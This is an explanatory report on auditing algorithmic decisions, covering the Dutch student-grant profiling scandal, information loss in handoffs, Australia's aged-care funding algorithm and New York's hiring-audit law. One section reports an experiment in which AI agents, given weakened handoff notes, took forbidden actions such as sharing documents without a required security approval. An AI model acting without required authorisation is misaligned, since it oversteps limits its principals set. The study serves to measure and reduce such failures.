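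The tool begins with all students in one group and splits it into two sets of similar students. It then splits the set that varies most in the outcome, which here is whether the profile rated a student as high risk. It repeats this until further splits would make the groups too small. To avoid mistaking chance for bias, Holstege and colleagues formed the groups using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They left out students whose risk was unknown.

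| Group found by the tool (2014) | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool had no access to the shares in the last column. Holstege and colleagues estimated them afterwards from totals supplied by Statistics Netherlands, and the estimates match the known disparity well.

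The test was fairly easy, however, because the tool sorted students by education, age and distance, which also largely determined the score. It was therefore likely to separate high scores from low ones. Without the data from Statistics Netherlands, an auditor would have learned only that DUO's formula gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, which the formula already showed. Someone would still have had to suspect a link with migration background and find a way to check it. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool can't establish discrimination and describe it as a starting point for human experts.

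They also applied the method only to the profile, where the smaller part of the disparity arose. An auditor with records of staff selections could use the same method to find groups that staff selected unusually often. The groups also depend on the method's settings. An earlier run in Algorithm Audit's addendum put 27,196 students in the group with the most high scores, all at the higher levels of vocational education.

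### Apology and repayment

On 1 March 2024, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Dijkgraaf based this conclusion on PwC's investigation and wrote that the ministry and DUO had designed the process without a sound basis. After the data from Statistics Netherlands arrived two months later, DUO acknowledged that the distortion was even stronger than PwC's work had suggested, NL Times reported.

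The Dutch Data Protection Authority also concluded that the algorithm discriminated. Computable reports that the authority found no objective justification for the criteria and considered DUO's processing of personal data unlawful. In November 2024, the cabinet decided to reverse every financial penalty from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. DUO began the first repayments in September 2025. Holstege and colleagues put the compensation plan at €61 million.

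The government reversed all the findings on the ground that DUO had obtained the information unlawfully, so it did not need to work out which ones were wrong. This spared students from having to prove their innocence years later. But some people who did misuse the grant will also get their money back, and nobody has established how many of the accused students were innocent.

The audits also measured only one kind of disadvantage. In *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International argues that DUO discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race, because the formula gave vocational students higher scores than university students. The addendum did not examine discrimination by socio-economic status. It also placed students whose grandparents had migrated in the Dutch-origin group, because Statistics Netherlands does not track them separately.

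A state commission on discrimination and racism has since advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO as an example, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Following this advice would have removed DUO's formula, but in 2019 almost all of the disparity in who got a visit arose when staff chose students from the list. DUO switched to random checks in 2023, which also removes that choice, as long as inspectors visit every student in the sample.

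## What is lost in handoffs, and how to measure an audit's coverage of them

The Dutch auditors could trace most of a disparity to particular steps because they counted the same groups of students before and after each one. But they had no record of what the people at each step told one another, such as what an inspector reported after a visit. Two 2026 experiments measured information loss directly. Both used chains of software, so the researchers knew exactly what one stage had established and could check whether it reached the next.

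### How a requirement becomes a remark

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that carry out tasks) invented office jobs, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. Each job came with a restriction, such as requiring a security approval that nobody had given yet. One agent reviewed the full record and identified the restriction. A second wrote a handoff note. A third, which saw the note but not the company's policy, chose what to do. The reviewing agent identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any loss of that information happened after the review.

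In one example, the reviewer reports that approval is missing. According to the note, the approval is a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the document anyway.

The table gives results for some of the ways of writing the note. A note kept the restriction if it still made the action depend on resolving the problem.

| Type of note | Runs | Notes that kept the restriction | Runs with a forbidden action |
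|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of the restriction | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Rewording around a plan or deadline | 120 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Rewording as an "ownership summary" | 120 | 65.8% | 30.8% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Repeated summaries | 72 | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Summary that keeps a fixed set of fields | 72 | 72.2% | 0% |

An auditor who searched these notes for the word "approval" could find it in a note that no longer treated approval as a condition. How often notes lose the restriction is also not a very good predictor of how often agents take forbidden actions. Repeated summaries lost the restriction almost every time, yet led to about half as many forbidden actions as notes that left the approval for the next agent.

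A safe decision can also follow a bad note. Sun and colleagues ran 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, through two versions of the last agent, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full restriction to the notes reduced that rate to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without changing the notes, reduced it to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes were still damaged. Anyone checking only the final actions would see little difference between the two remedies. At Ruth's agency, a caseworker who phoned every claimant before refusing a claim would have caught the mistake about her hours, but the agency's decisions would look fine only while that caseworker was at work.

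The loss rates are high partly because of the design. The researchers chose rewordings that were likely to weaken the restriction, and they had the last agent treat the note as authoritative and proceed if it contained only a caveat. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 58.3% of its runs. These rates are therefore not a good estimate of what would happen in an ordinary office, or even in an ordinary chain of agents.

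### When the right file does not arrive

The other experiment tracked an object instead of a restriction. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 600 questions, each with a table whose cells linked to Wikipedia passages. Each model picked the page it needed. A retrieval step then fetched five passages from a collection of 286,270, and a second model had to answer from what it received.

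That made 1,800 planned records. In 1,463 of them, the model picked the same page as the dataset's own link and the page was in the collection, so there was no dispute about which page should be fetched. Vohra and colleagues tried nine ways of fetching it. Two deterministic rules, which looked up the page by its exact key or exact title, returned it every time. The other seven used the title as a search query and ranked the results. The best of these left the page out of the top five in 14 records (1.0%), and the worst, a keyword search of the body text alone, left it out in 389 (26.6%).

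Every rule started with the same information, but a quarter of the pages could still go missing because of how the software passed that information on. As expected, an exact lookup finds the exact page. Similarly, a caseworker who types "Hale, back pain" into a search box and reads the first five files might miss the right one, when the claim number would have opened it.

Answers were correct about 29 to 31 percentage points more often when the five passages included the page that was otherwise missing, though the other passages differed too. To isolate the page's effect, Vohra and colleagues deleted it in 64 cases and left everything else in place. The share of correct answers fell by 78 percentage points, while deleting another passage of similar length did not measurably lower it. They had chosen these cases because the page had made a difference before, so the size of the drop is not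 typical.

In another 329 records, the model picked a different page from the one in the dataset. If the page it picked arrives, the handoff has worked, though the choice may still be wrong. An auditor who checks only whether the dataset's page arrived will confuse wrong choices with failed handoffs, even though the two need different repairs. The "10" on Ruth's form also reached the software intact, but it already left out her bad weeks. An auditor therefore has to compare each record with the original information as well as with the record just before it.

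### How far this applies to organisations

Neither experiment put people in the chain, so the percentages don't carry over to a benefits office or a hospital. A caseworker can call the colleague who wrote a confusing note, remember a similar case, or refuse to act. People also get tired, skip pages and mishear things, unlike software that copies a field. An auditor can still apply the same method to people by establishing what one person knew or decided, then checking what the next person received and whether it still limited what that person could do.

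Requirements also get lost in organisations without AI agents. Australia's employment department unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 1,009 jobseekers because it had not updated a core computer system after the law changed, according to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1 009 job seekers benefits*. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson said in a statement on the case, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, that all agencies could learn from it to keep automated decisions lawful and to continue testing them. This single case does not show how often such losses occur.

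Few auditors have examined handoffs. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* started from 4,259 search results and found only 58 documents about AI audits that treated the connections between parts, or between a system and its surroundings, as central. This ratio does not measure how many AI audits examine connections, because the search results included 1,443 duplicates, as well as papers about using AI to audit something else. Only about 20 of the 58 apply an existing method, and the rest propose or conceptualise one. A third concern healthcare, and only three concern public services. The searches ended in November 2024, so newer work is missing.

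The review contrasts this with aviation, where auditors come from outside, follow a traceable process under a published standard, and test for a fault at the level where it would occur, which means testing parts together if they might fail together. Even this regime can fail, as it did when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The review attributes the crashes partly to control software that went into service without adequate review and partly to the pilots' lack of training in countering its errors.

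### An assessment that assessors cannot correct

Australia's system for allocating home care to older people has a different weakness because it lacks one of the handoffs it needs. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding and another sets their priority in the queue. The assessors work for contractors, and the funding algorithm follows fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists this is not artificial intelligence, but the label makes little difference to an auditor of handoffs.

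There are eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to an expert article in the Hindustan Times, *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement for the purpose of subsection 583(6) of the Aged Care Act* (2025) states that an algorithm makes the classification decision for ongoing home support. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong cannot change it. The department's guidance of May 2025 had allowed assessors to adjust results, and HelloCare reports that the tool had buttons for this. According to Aged Care Guide, the government removed the override without consulting care providers or consumer advocates.

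In a report on the tool published on 26 October 2026, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), which describes her case, adds that assessors still help prepare the care plan and approve some services, but only within the limits set by the algorithm.

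Other handoffs were weak. The department did not enforce the contractors' quality-control duties or verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The department also made too little use of complaints to find faults. In its defence, it cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

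His investigation was not an outcome audit, because it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or count how many were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* does report that Anderson called many of them inappropriate. Aged Care Guide reports that formal reviews upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, a reversal rate of 59%. As with Medicare appeals, that rate covers only people who asked for a review and saw it through, so it does not show how often the results were wrong overall.

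Because nobody can override the algorithm, its result would match the final decision in every case an auditor checked, even if the assessors disagreed with it. An auditor should therefore list both the existing handoffs and those that staff need but don't have.

The auditor could also create the missing record by asking assessors, in a random sample of 300 cases, to write down the funding level they would choose before they see the algorithm's result. If their choice matched the algorithm's in 240 cases, was higher in 45 and lower in 15, outside clinicians could first judge the 60 disputed cases without knowing which answer was the assessor's and which was the algorithm's. They would also need to judge some of the 240 cases where the two agreed, since an assessor and an algorithm can make the same mistake.

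The department argues that funds are limited and that a standard method shares them out consistently. Its concern about consistency is reasonable, since most of the disparity in the Dutch student-grant checks arose when staff used their discretion. An override would add another handoff to audit, and the auditor would need to know who used it, for whom and why.

The department only noted Anderson's recommendation to let humans substitute their own decision, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to start in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm.

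### Measuring coverage step by step

A route for exceptional cases will carry few people, so an audit can easily miss it. An auditor who wants to report handoff coverage honestly has to do five things:

1. List every handoff, including overrides, escalations and appeals. Staff should help with the list, because official diagrams leave out workarounds such as a private spreadsheet or a phone call.
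2. For each handoff, record what the sender sent, what the recipient received, and what the recipient had the power to change.
3. Draw cases at random and trace each one from the person's first contact to the final effect.
4. Report the results for each route separately.
5. Name everything that the audit could not observe.

Suppose an auditor traces 300 random claims at Ruth's agency and gets the following results.

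| Handoff | Claims that used it | Claims the auditor could check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant to clerk | 300 | 180 (no recording of the others) | 60% |
| Form to software | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Software to caseworker | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Caseworker to letter template | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Letter to claimant | 300 | 0 (no proof of delivery) | 0% |
| Escalation to a senior caseworker | 6 | 6 | 100% |
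| Appeal to the tribunal | 12 | 9 (three files missing) | 75% |

If the auditor reported only that it checked 1,095 of 1,518 handoffs, or 72%, it would leave out the most useful facts. Coverage is weakest at the two points where the agency deals directly with claimants, including the phone call in which Ruth's information got lost. The auditor also has not traced any claim from end to end, because nobody can show that any letter arrived.

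Missing cases need as much care as missing handoffs. If the auditor finds that clerks misrecorded 9 of the 180 calls, the error rate among those calls is 5%. For the whole sample, it could be anywhere from 3%, if the other 120 calls were all recorded correctly, to 43%, if none were. Vohra and colleagues designed a record format that lists every expected record in advance. If only one of two expected records turns up, the format labels the run "unverifiable", even if the surviving record passes and would otherwise give a score of 100%. An audit can do the same by fixing its list of claims before it asks for the files, and by publishing the gaps as part of its declared scope.

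### Small losses and rare routes

Every claim at Ruth's agency goes through the first five handoffs in the table. Suppose each handoff passes on the information intact in 97% of cases. If faults are independent, about 86% of claims (0.97⁵) would get through all five intact. Out of 10,000 claims, about 1,400 would be damaged in at least one handoff. To get 95% of claims through intact, each handoff would need to work about 99% of the time.

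Faults may not be independent, though. If the same claims go wrong at every step, perhaps those from people whose condition fluctuates, 97% of all claims could still be intact. If each fault affects a different claim, the figure is 85%. Auditors can tell which figure is closer only by tracing the same claims through the whole chain, because separate samples at each handoff don't show whether the same claims keep going wrong.

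Similar arithmetic applies within a single step. The Australian tool combines 11 separate assessment instruments, and the article in the Hindustan Times warns that their errors compound but gives no error rates. If each instrument were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for about 72% of people. Some of the errors would not change anyone's funding level, and some might cancel out.

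A clean result needs just as much caution, because a random sample can miss faults by chance. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random claims are all free of faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who traces 300 random claims and finds no faults can therefore say, by the usual 95% standard, that the true rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

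That limit applies to claims overall, not to each route. If 2% of claims go to a senior caseworker, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if 39% of escalated claims had a fault, six random ones would have a 5% chance of including none. So the audit limits the overall fault rate to about 1%, but the rate for escalated claims only to about 39%. If an agency truthfully announced "no faults in 300 cases", someone with an escalated claim would learn almost nothing from it.

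The auditor can solve this by sampling each route separately. It would have to trace 15,000 claims from a sample of all claims to get about 300 escalated ones, but only 300 if it sampled from the list of escalated claims. An agency with 10,000 claims a year would have about 200 escalations, so the auditor could trace them all. It would then have to give the escalated claims less weight in any overall figure, as the Medicare auditors did when they sampled large and small insurers at different rates.

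### Testing the reviewers with seeded errors

All these limits assume that reviewers notice every fault in the files they read. An auditor can test this with *seeded errors*, which are faults planted in copies of case files.

Suppose the auditor mixes 40 files with planted faults into the 300 real ones, and the reviewers find 28 of the 40, or 70%. If they also report 21 faults in the real files, the best estimate is that there are 30, since 21 is 70% of 30. Because only 40 faults were planted, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would put the number of real faults between about 26 and 38. If they had found no real faults, a detection rate of 70% would raise the upper limit on the fault rate from 1% to 1.4%.

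The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Almost anyone will notice a missing page, so a better test would change "do not refuse without a medical report" to "a medical report would be helpful", or replace Ruth's answer about good and bad weeks with "ten hours a week". Someone from outside the agency should choose the faults, because the agency might pick easy ones. The auditor should also include files known to be sound and count any objections to them, because a reviewer could find all 40 planted faults by objecting to everything.

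The auditor should plant faults only in copies of claims, because a false figure in a live claim could cause someone to lose their benefit. Reviewers can know that the auditor uses planted faults as long as they don't know which files contain them.

Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for a test with planted faults. Sun and colleagues asked five AI models to judge 240 handoff notes and compared their verdicts with those of the study's automatic checker. On whether a note said who had to give the approval, the models agreed with one another 93% of the time, but their majority verdict matched the checker's only 65% of the time. At least one of the two methods was often wrong, and the models' agreement could not show which. When auditors plant a fault, they know the right answer, but they can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so a good score does not rule out other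 kinds.

### How much tracing is enough

There is no accepted minimum for handoff coverage. The EU's AI Act calls for audits of quality management, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points out that the Act gives little guidance on where in a system to conduct them. Coverage can be very low in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work that automated monitors flag each week.

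The best argument for tracing every case is that samples miss rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, even though the fault harms ten people out of 10,000. Full tracing could find all ten so that their claims can be corrected. It would also prevent the agency from preparing the sampled files more carefully than the rest.

But full tracing is expensive. If one claim takes three hours, a sample of 300 takes 900 hours, about half a year's work for one person. All 10,000 would take 30,000 hours, about a year's work for 18 people. An agency might do more good by spending that money on caseworkers with time to phone claimants. Reviewers with 10,000 files to get through may also read each one less carefully, and could miss more errors than if they had checked a sample well.

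Privacy is another objection to full tracing. To trace Ruth's claim, a stranger has to listen to her phone call, read her medical history and find out that she lost her flat. Full tracing would do this to every claimant, including those happy with their decision. It would also combine records now held by five organisations and people, and a leak of the combined file would be worse than a leak of any one holder's records.

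An audit can realistically cover every handoff between computers, because checking them doesn't take many people or much private information. A program can compare the number the form sent with the number the supplier's software received for all 10,000 claims, and show the auditor only the mismatches. The program can't tell whether the clerk understood Ruth, so the auditor still needs people to listen to a random sample of calls and to trace most or all of the claims on rare routes.

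The size of the random sample should depend on how much undetected harm is tolerable. An auditor who traces 59 claims and finds no faults can put the fault rate below about 5%, and tracing 59 claims costs about a fifth as much as tracing 300. But at an agency with 10,000 claims a year, a rate just under 5% would mean almost 500 damaged claims. That may be acceptable if the usual result is a misspelt name on a letter. If people can lose their homes, the auditor should trace 300 claims, and should set that number before seeing any results.

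## New York City's hiring-audit law and its definition of an independent auditor

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is one of the few laws that specify both what an audit of AI-assisted decisions must measure and who may carry it out. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. When the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

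### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. *The Rules of the City of New York* limit this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

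Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score 50% of the weight and work experience 30%, while the other gives them 40% each. Only the first employer needs an audit.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law covers screening at any stage, not only the final choice. The law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people haven't applied for a specific job yet.

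An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination, such as Hispanic women:

- selection rate = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

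If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 180 women (25%), the impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median.

US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

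The employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The test of independence

In the first draft of the rules, an auditor only had to be someone not involved in using or developing the tool, as JD Supra explains. The final rules demand someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and disqualify anyone who:

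- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- works, at any point during the audit, for an employer or agency that wants to use the tool, or for its vendor
- has, at any point during the audit, a direct financial interest or a material indirect one in any of them

This test excludes some obvious conflicts of interest but leaves a good deal open.

| Question | Under New York's rules |
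|---|---|
| Can someone who helped build the tool audit it? | No |
| Can an auditor own shares in the vendor? | No |
| Can an auditor join the vendor the day after finishing the report? | Yes |
| Can the employer or vendor choose the auditor? | Yes |
| Can the vendor coordinate the collection of the data? | Yes |
| Does the city have to approve the auditor? | No |
| Must a second auditor repeat any of the work? | No |

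The employer or vendor that chooses the auditor usually pays it too, an arrangement that an experiment in Gujarat, India, put to the test.

The law has an equally serious gap concerning who controls the data. Suppose a vendor collects records from ten employers and leaves out an eleventh, where the impact ratio was 0.5. An auditor who meets all three conditions could calculate the ratio for the other ten correctly and still publish a misleading result. The summary must explain where the data came from, and DCWP says it should also give the reason for any limit on region or period. But no rule requires the auditor to compare the file with a complete list of applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the law to illustrate wider problems with auditors' access to systems, the evidence they need and how to interpret it.

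For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers had to work out the definitions themselves.

### Audits that nobody can find

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had published audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

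The other 373 employers, which had no audit report, did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders can't count the employers that don't comply. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

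Employers have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results.

Published audits may therefore make the tools in use look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the results include a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of those 50 employers keep the result private, along with 5 of the others, the public sees 55 audits, and 45 of them (82%) have no ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 in the published reports. Yet people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. They were giving an impression from their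 work, not a measurement, but the published audits can't rule it out.

### The State Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews.

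This back-check of the regulator revealed a problem that DCWP's own figures would not have shown. But the 17 cases are possible violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't give a rate of non-compliance. They also concern employers' duties under the law, and a company can post its audit on time even if the ratios in it are wrong.

DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a statement from DiNapoli's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints could not make up for this because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that DCWP received two complaints and that only three of the state auditors' twelve test calls reached the right department. The agency has since agreed to most of the state audit's recommendations,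 according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That is a much higher rate than nine in 386, but the two figures come from different samples and count different units. A full audit contains 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their fourteen combinations, and a single low ratio puts the whole audit in the 53%.

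In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several audits, applicants whose demographic group was unknown far outnumbered those whose group was known.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 90 of 500 in group B. The selection rates are 20% and 18%, so the impact ratio for B is 0.90. The tool also selects 40 of another 300 applicants who did not state their group.

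| Who the 300 might be | Rate for A | Rate for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 20.0% | 18.0% | 0.90 |
| 200 from A and 100 from B, selected at the same rate | 18.9% | 17.2% | 0.91 |
| 200 from A and 100 from B, with all 40 selected from A | 20.0% | 15.0% | 0.75 |
| The 40 selected all from A, the 260 rejected all from B | 23.1% | 11.8% | 0.51 |

The last row is the worst case for B, with 240 of A's 1,040 applicants selected and 90 of B's 760. The true figures could also favour B. If the 40 selected applicants all belonged to B and the 260 rejected ones to A, A's ratio would be 0.66. The published 0.90 therefore doesn't show which group the tool favours.

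Gerchick and colleagues used a simpler calculation that changes one group at a time. It treats all 300 as rejected applicants from group B and keeps group A's rate at 20%, which gives a ratio of 0.56. When they applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, they found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They consider both assumptions unlikely to hold in practice, and neither figure measures how many ratios are actually below 0.8.

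The employer has to publish the 300 in this example but not the 40. Without the 40, a reader can conclude only that B's ratio is at least 0.45. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for applicants of unknown group, which would need no new data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) makes the same point about the nine disclosures it proposes.

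Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. There is a good statistical reason for this, because a single decision can change a small group's selection rate substantially. If a tool scores 15 Native American applicants, for example, selecting one more raises their rate by almost 7 percentage points. But Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups, so the law gives the least protection to the people with the least data. Auditors could instead publish the raw counts and combine several years of data.

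### Data from other jobs and other employers

The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance does not distinguish between a ratio calculated across all positions and one calculated for each position. Pooling can hide a large disparity, as in this invented case.

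| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Sales assistant | 60 of 100 (60%) | 108 of 300 (36%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women have a much lower acceptance rate than men in both jobs. The pooled ratio is still 1.0 because most of the women applied for the job with the higher acceptance rate.

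Pooling also makes it hard to know whose applicants an audit describes. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal. But someone applying to JetBlue would want to know how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants, and could not tell from the report how many of them it included.

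If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP sets no standards. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data. In one case, the auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random-number generator. With enough such applicants, every group's ratio will be close to 1, no matter how biased the tool is.

Another problem is that the rule for scoring tools compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The official ratio for women is 480/520, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 70/130, or 0.54.

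### From the tool's ratio to the job offer

The tool's ratio, even if calculated perfectly, would describe only one step in hiring. Recruiters then choose whom to interview from the tool's list, and managers choose whom to hire.

| Step | Men | Women | Ratio for women at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Advanced by the tool | 400 | 380 | 0.95 |
| Interviewed | 100 | 60 | 0.63 |
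| Hired | 20 | 9 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the ratios at each step, 0.95 × 0.63 × 0.75, gives a ratio of 0.45 for the whole process. The tool's audit would report 0.95, even though a woman who applied had less than half a man's chance of getting the job. As in the Dutch student-grant checks, most of the disparity arises after the software's step. Recruiters can also correct a tool's bias.

Overall figures can also hide disparities within a single step. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an audit of recruitment through Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone else was a man, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's was about 0.93. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio between the sexes was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs, and pay gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

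*Applied and Filtered* argues that an audit limited to the overall figures, like those under New York's law, would have missed these disparities. The comparison is slightly inexact because a New York audit covers even less in one respect. It measures whom the tool advanced but doesn't have to track who received a job offer.

The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. An employer could replace its software with a lottery and expect ratios close to 1. A ratio below 0.8 might reflect a real difference in applicants' qualifications. To check the tool's choices, an auditor would need to assess some applicants independently, including rejected ones, as the Medicare physicians did with refused treatments. New York City has started to look beyond the ratio. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how such tools affect employees.

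### Replies from employers and auditors

Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. A law of this kind needs a boundary so that employers don't have to commission yearly audits of simple tools, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by surname. Another employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, which removes the tool's bias but leaves open whether its replacement is fairer. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by a tool's purpose, so that any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, no matter how much weight the employer claimed to give it.

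There are reasonable arguments for pooling employers' records. A firm that hires a dozen people a year has too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, and a vendor with 200 customers can commission one audit instead of 200. But once the auditor has the pooled records, calculating separate ratios for the larger employers and the main types of job should cost little more.

Employers aren't to blame for all missing data on race and sex, because applicants may decline to state it and DCWP forbids auditors to infer it. The ban has some merit, since guesses from names or addresses can be wrong. A private employer also can't easily turn to a national statistics office for the data the way DUO did. But employers can still publish the outcomes for applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

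Auditors have criticised the law's minimum too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the auditing firm Eticas accepts that the impact ratio is convenient because auditors can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well, but calls it limited and misleading as the only measure of fairness. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who publish reports under the law, adds checks on how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks. Those checks may well improve an audit, but an employer looking for the cheapest legal option can hire an auditor who leaves them out.

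### California's register of auditors

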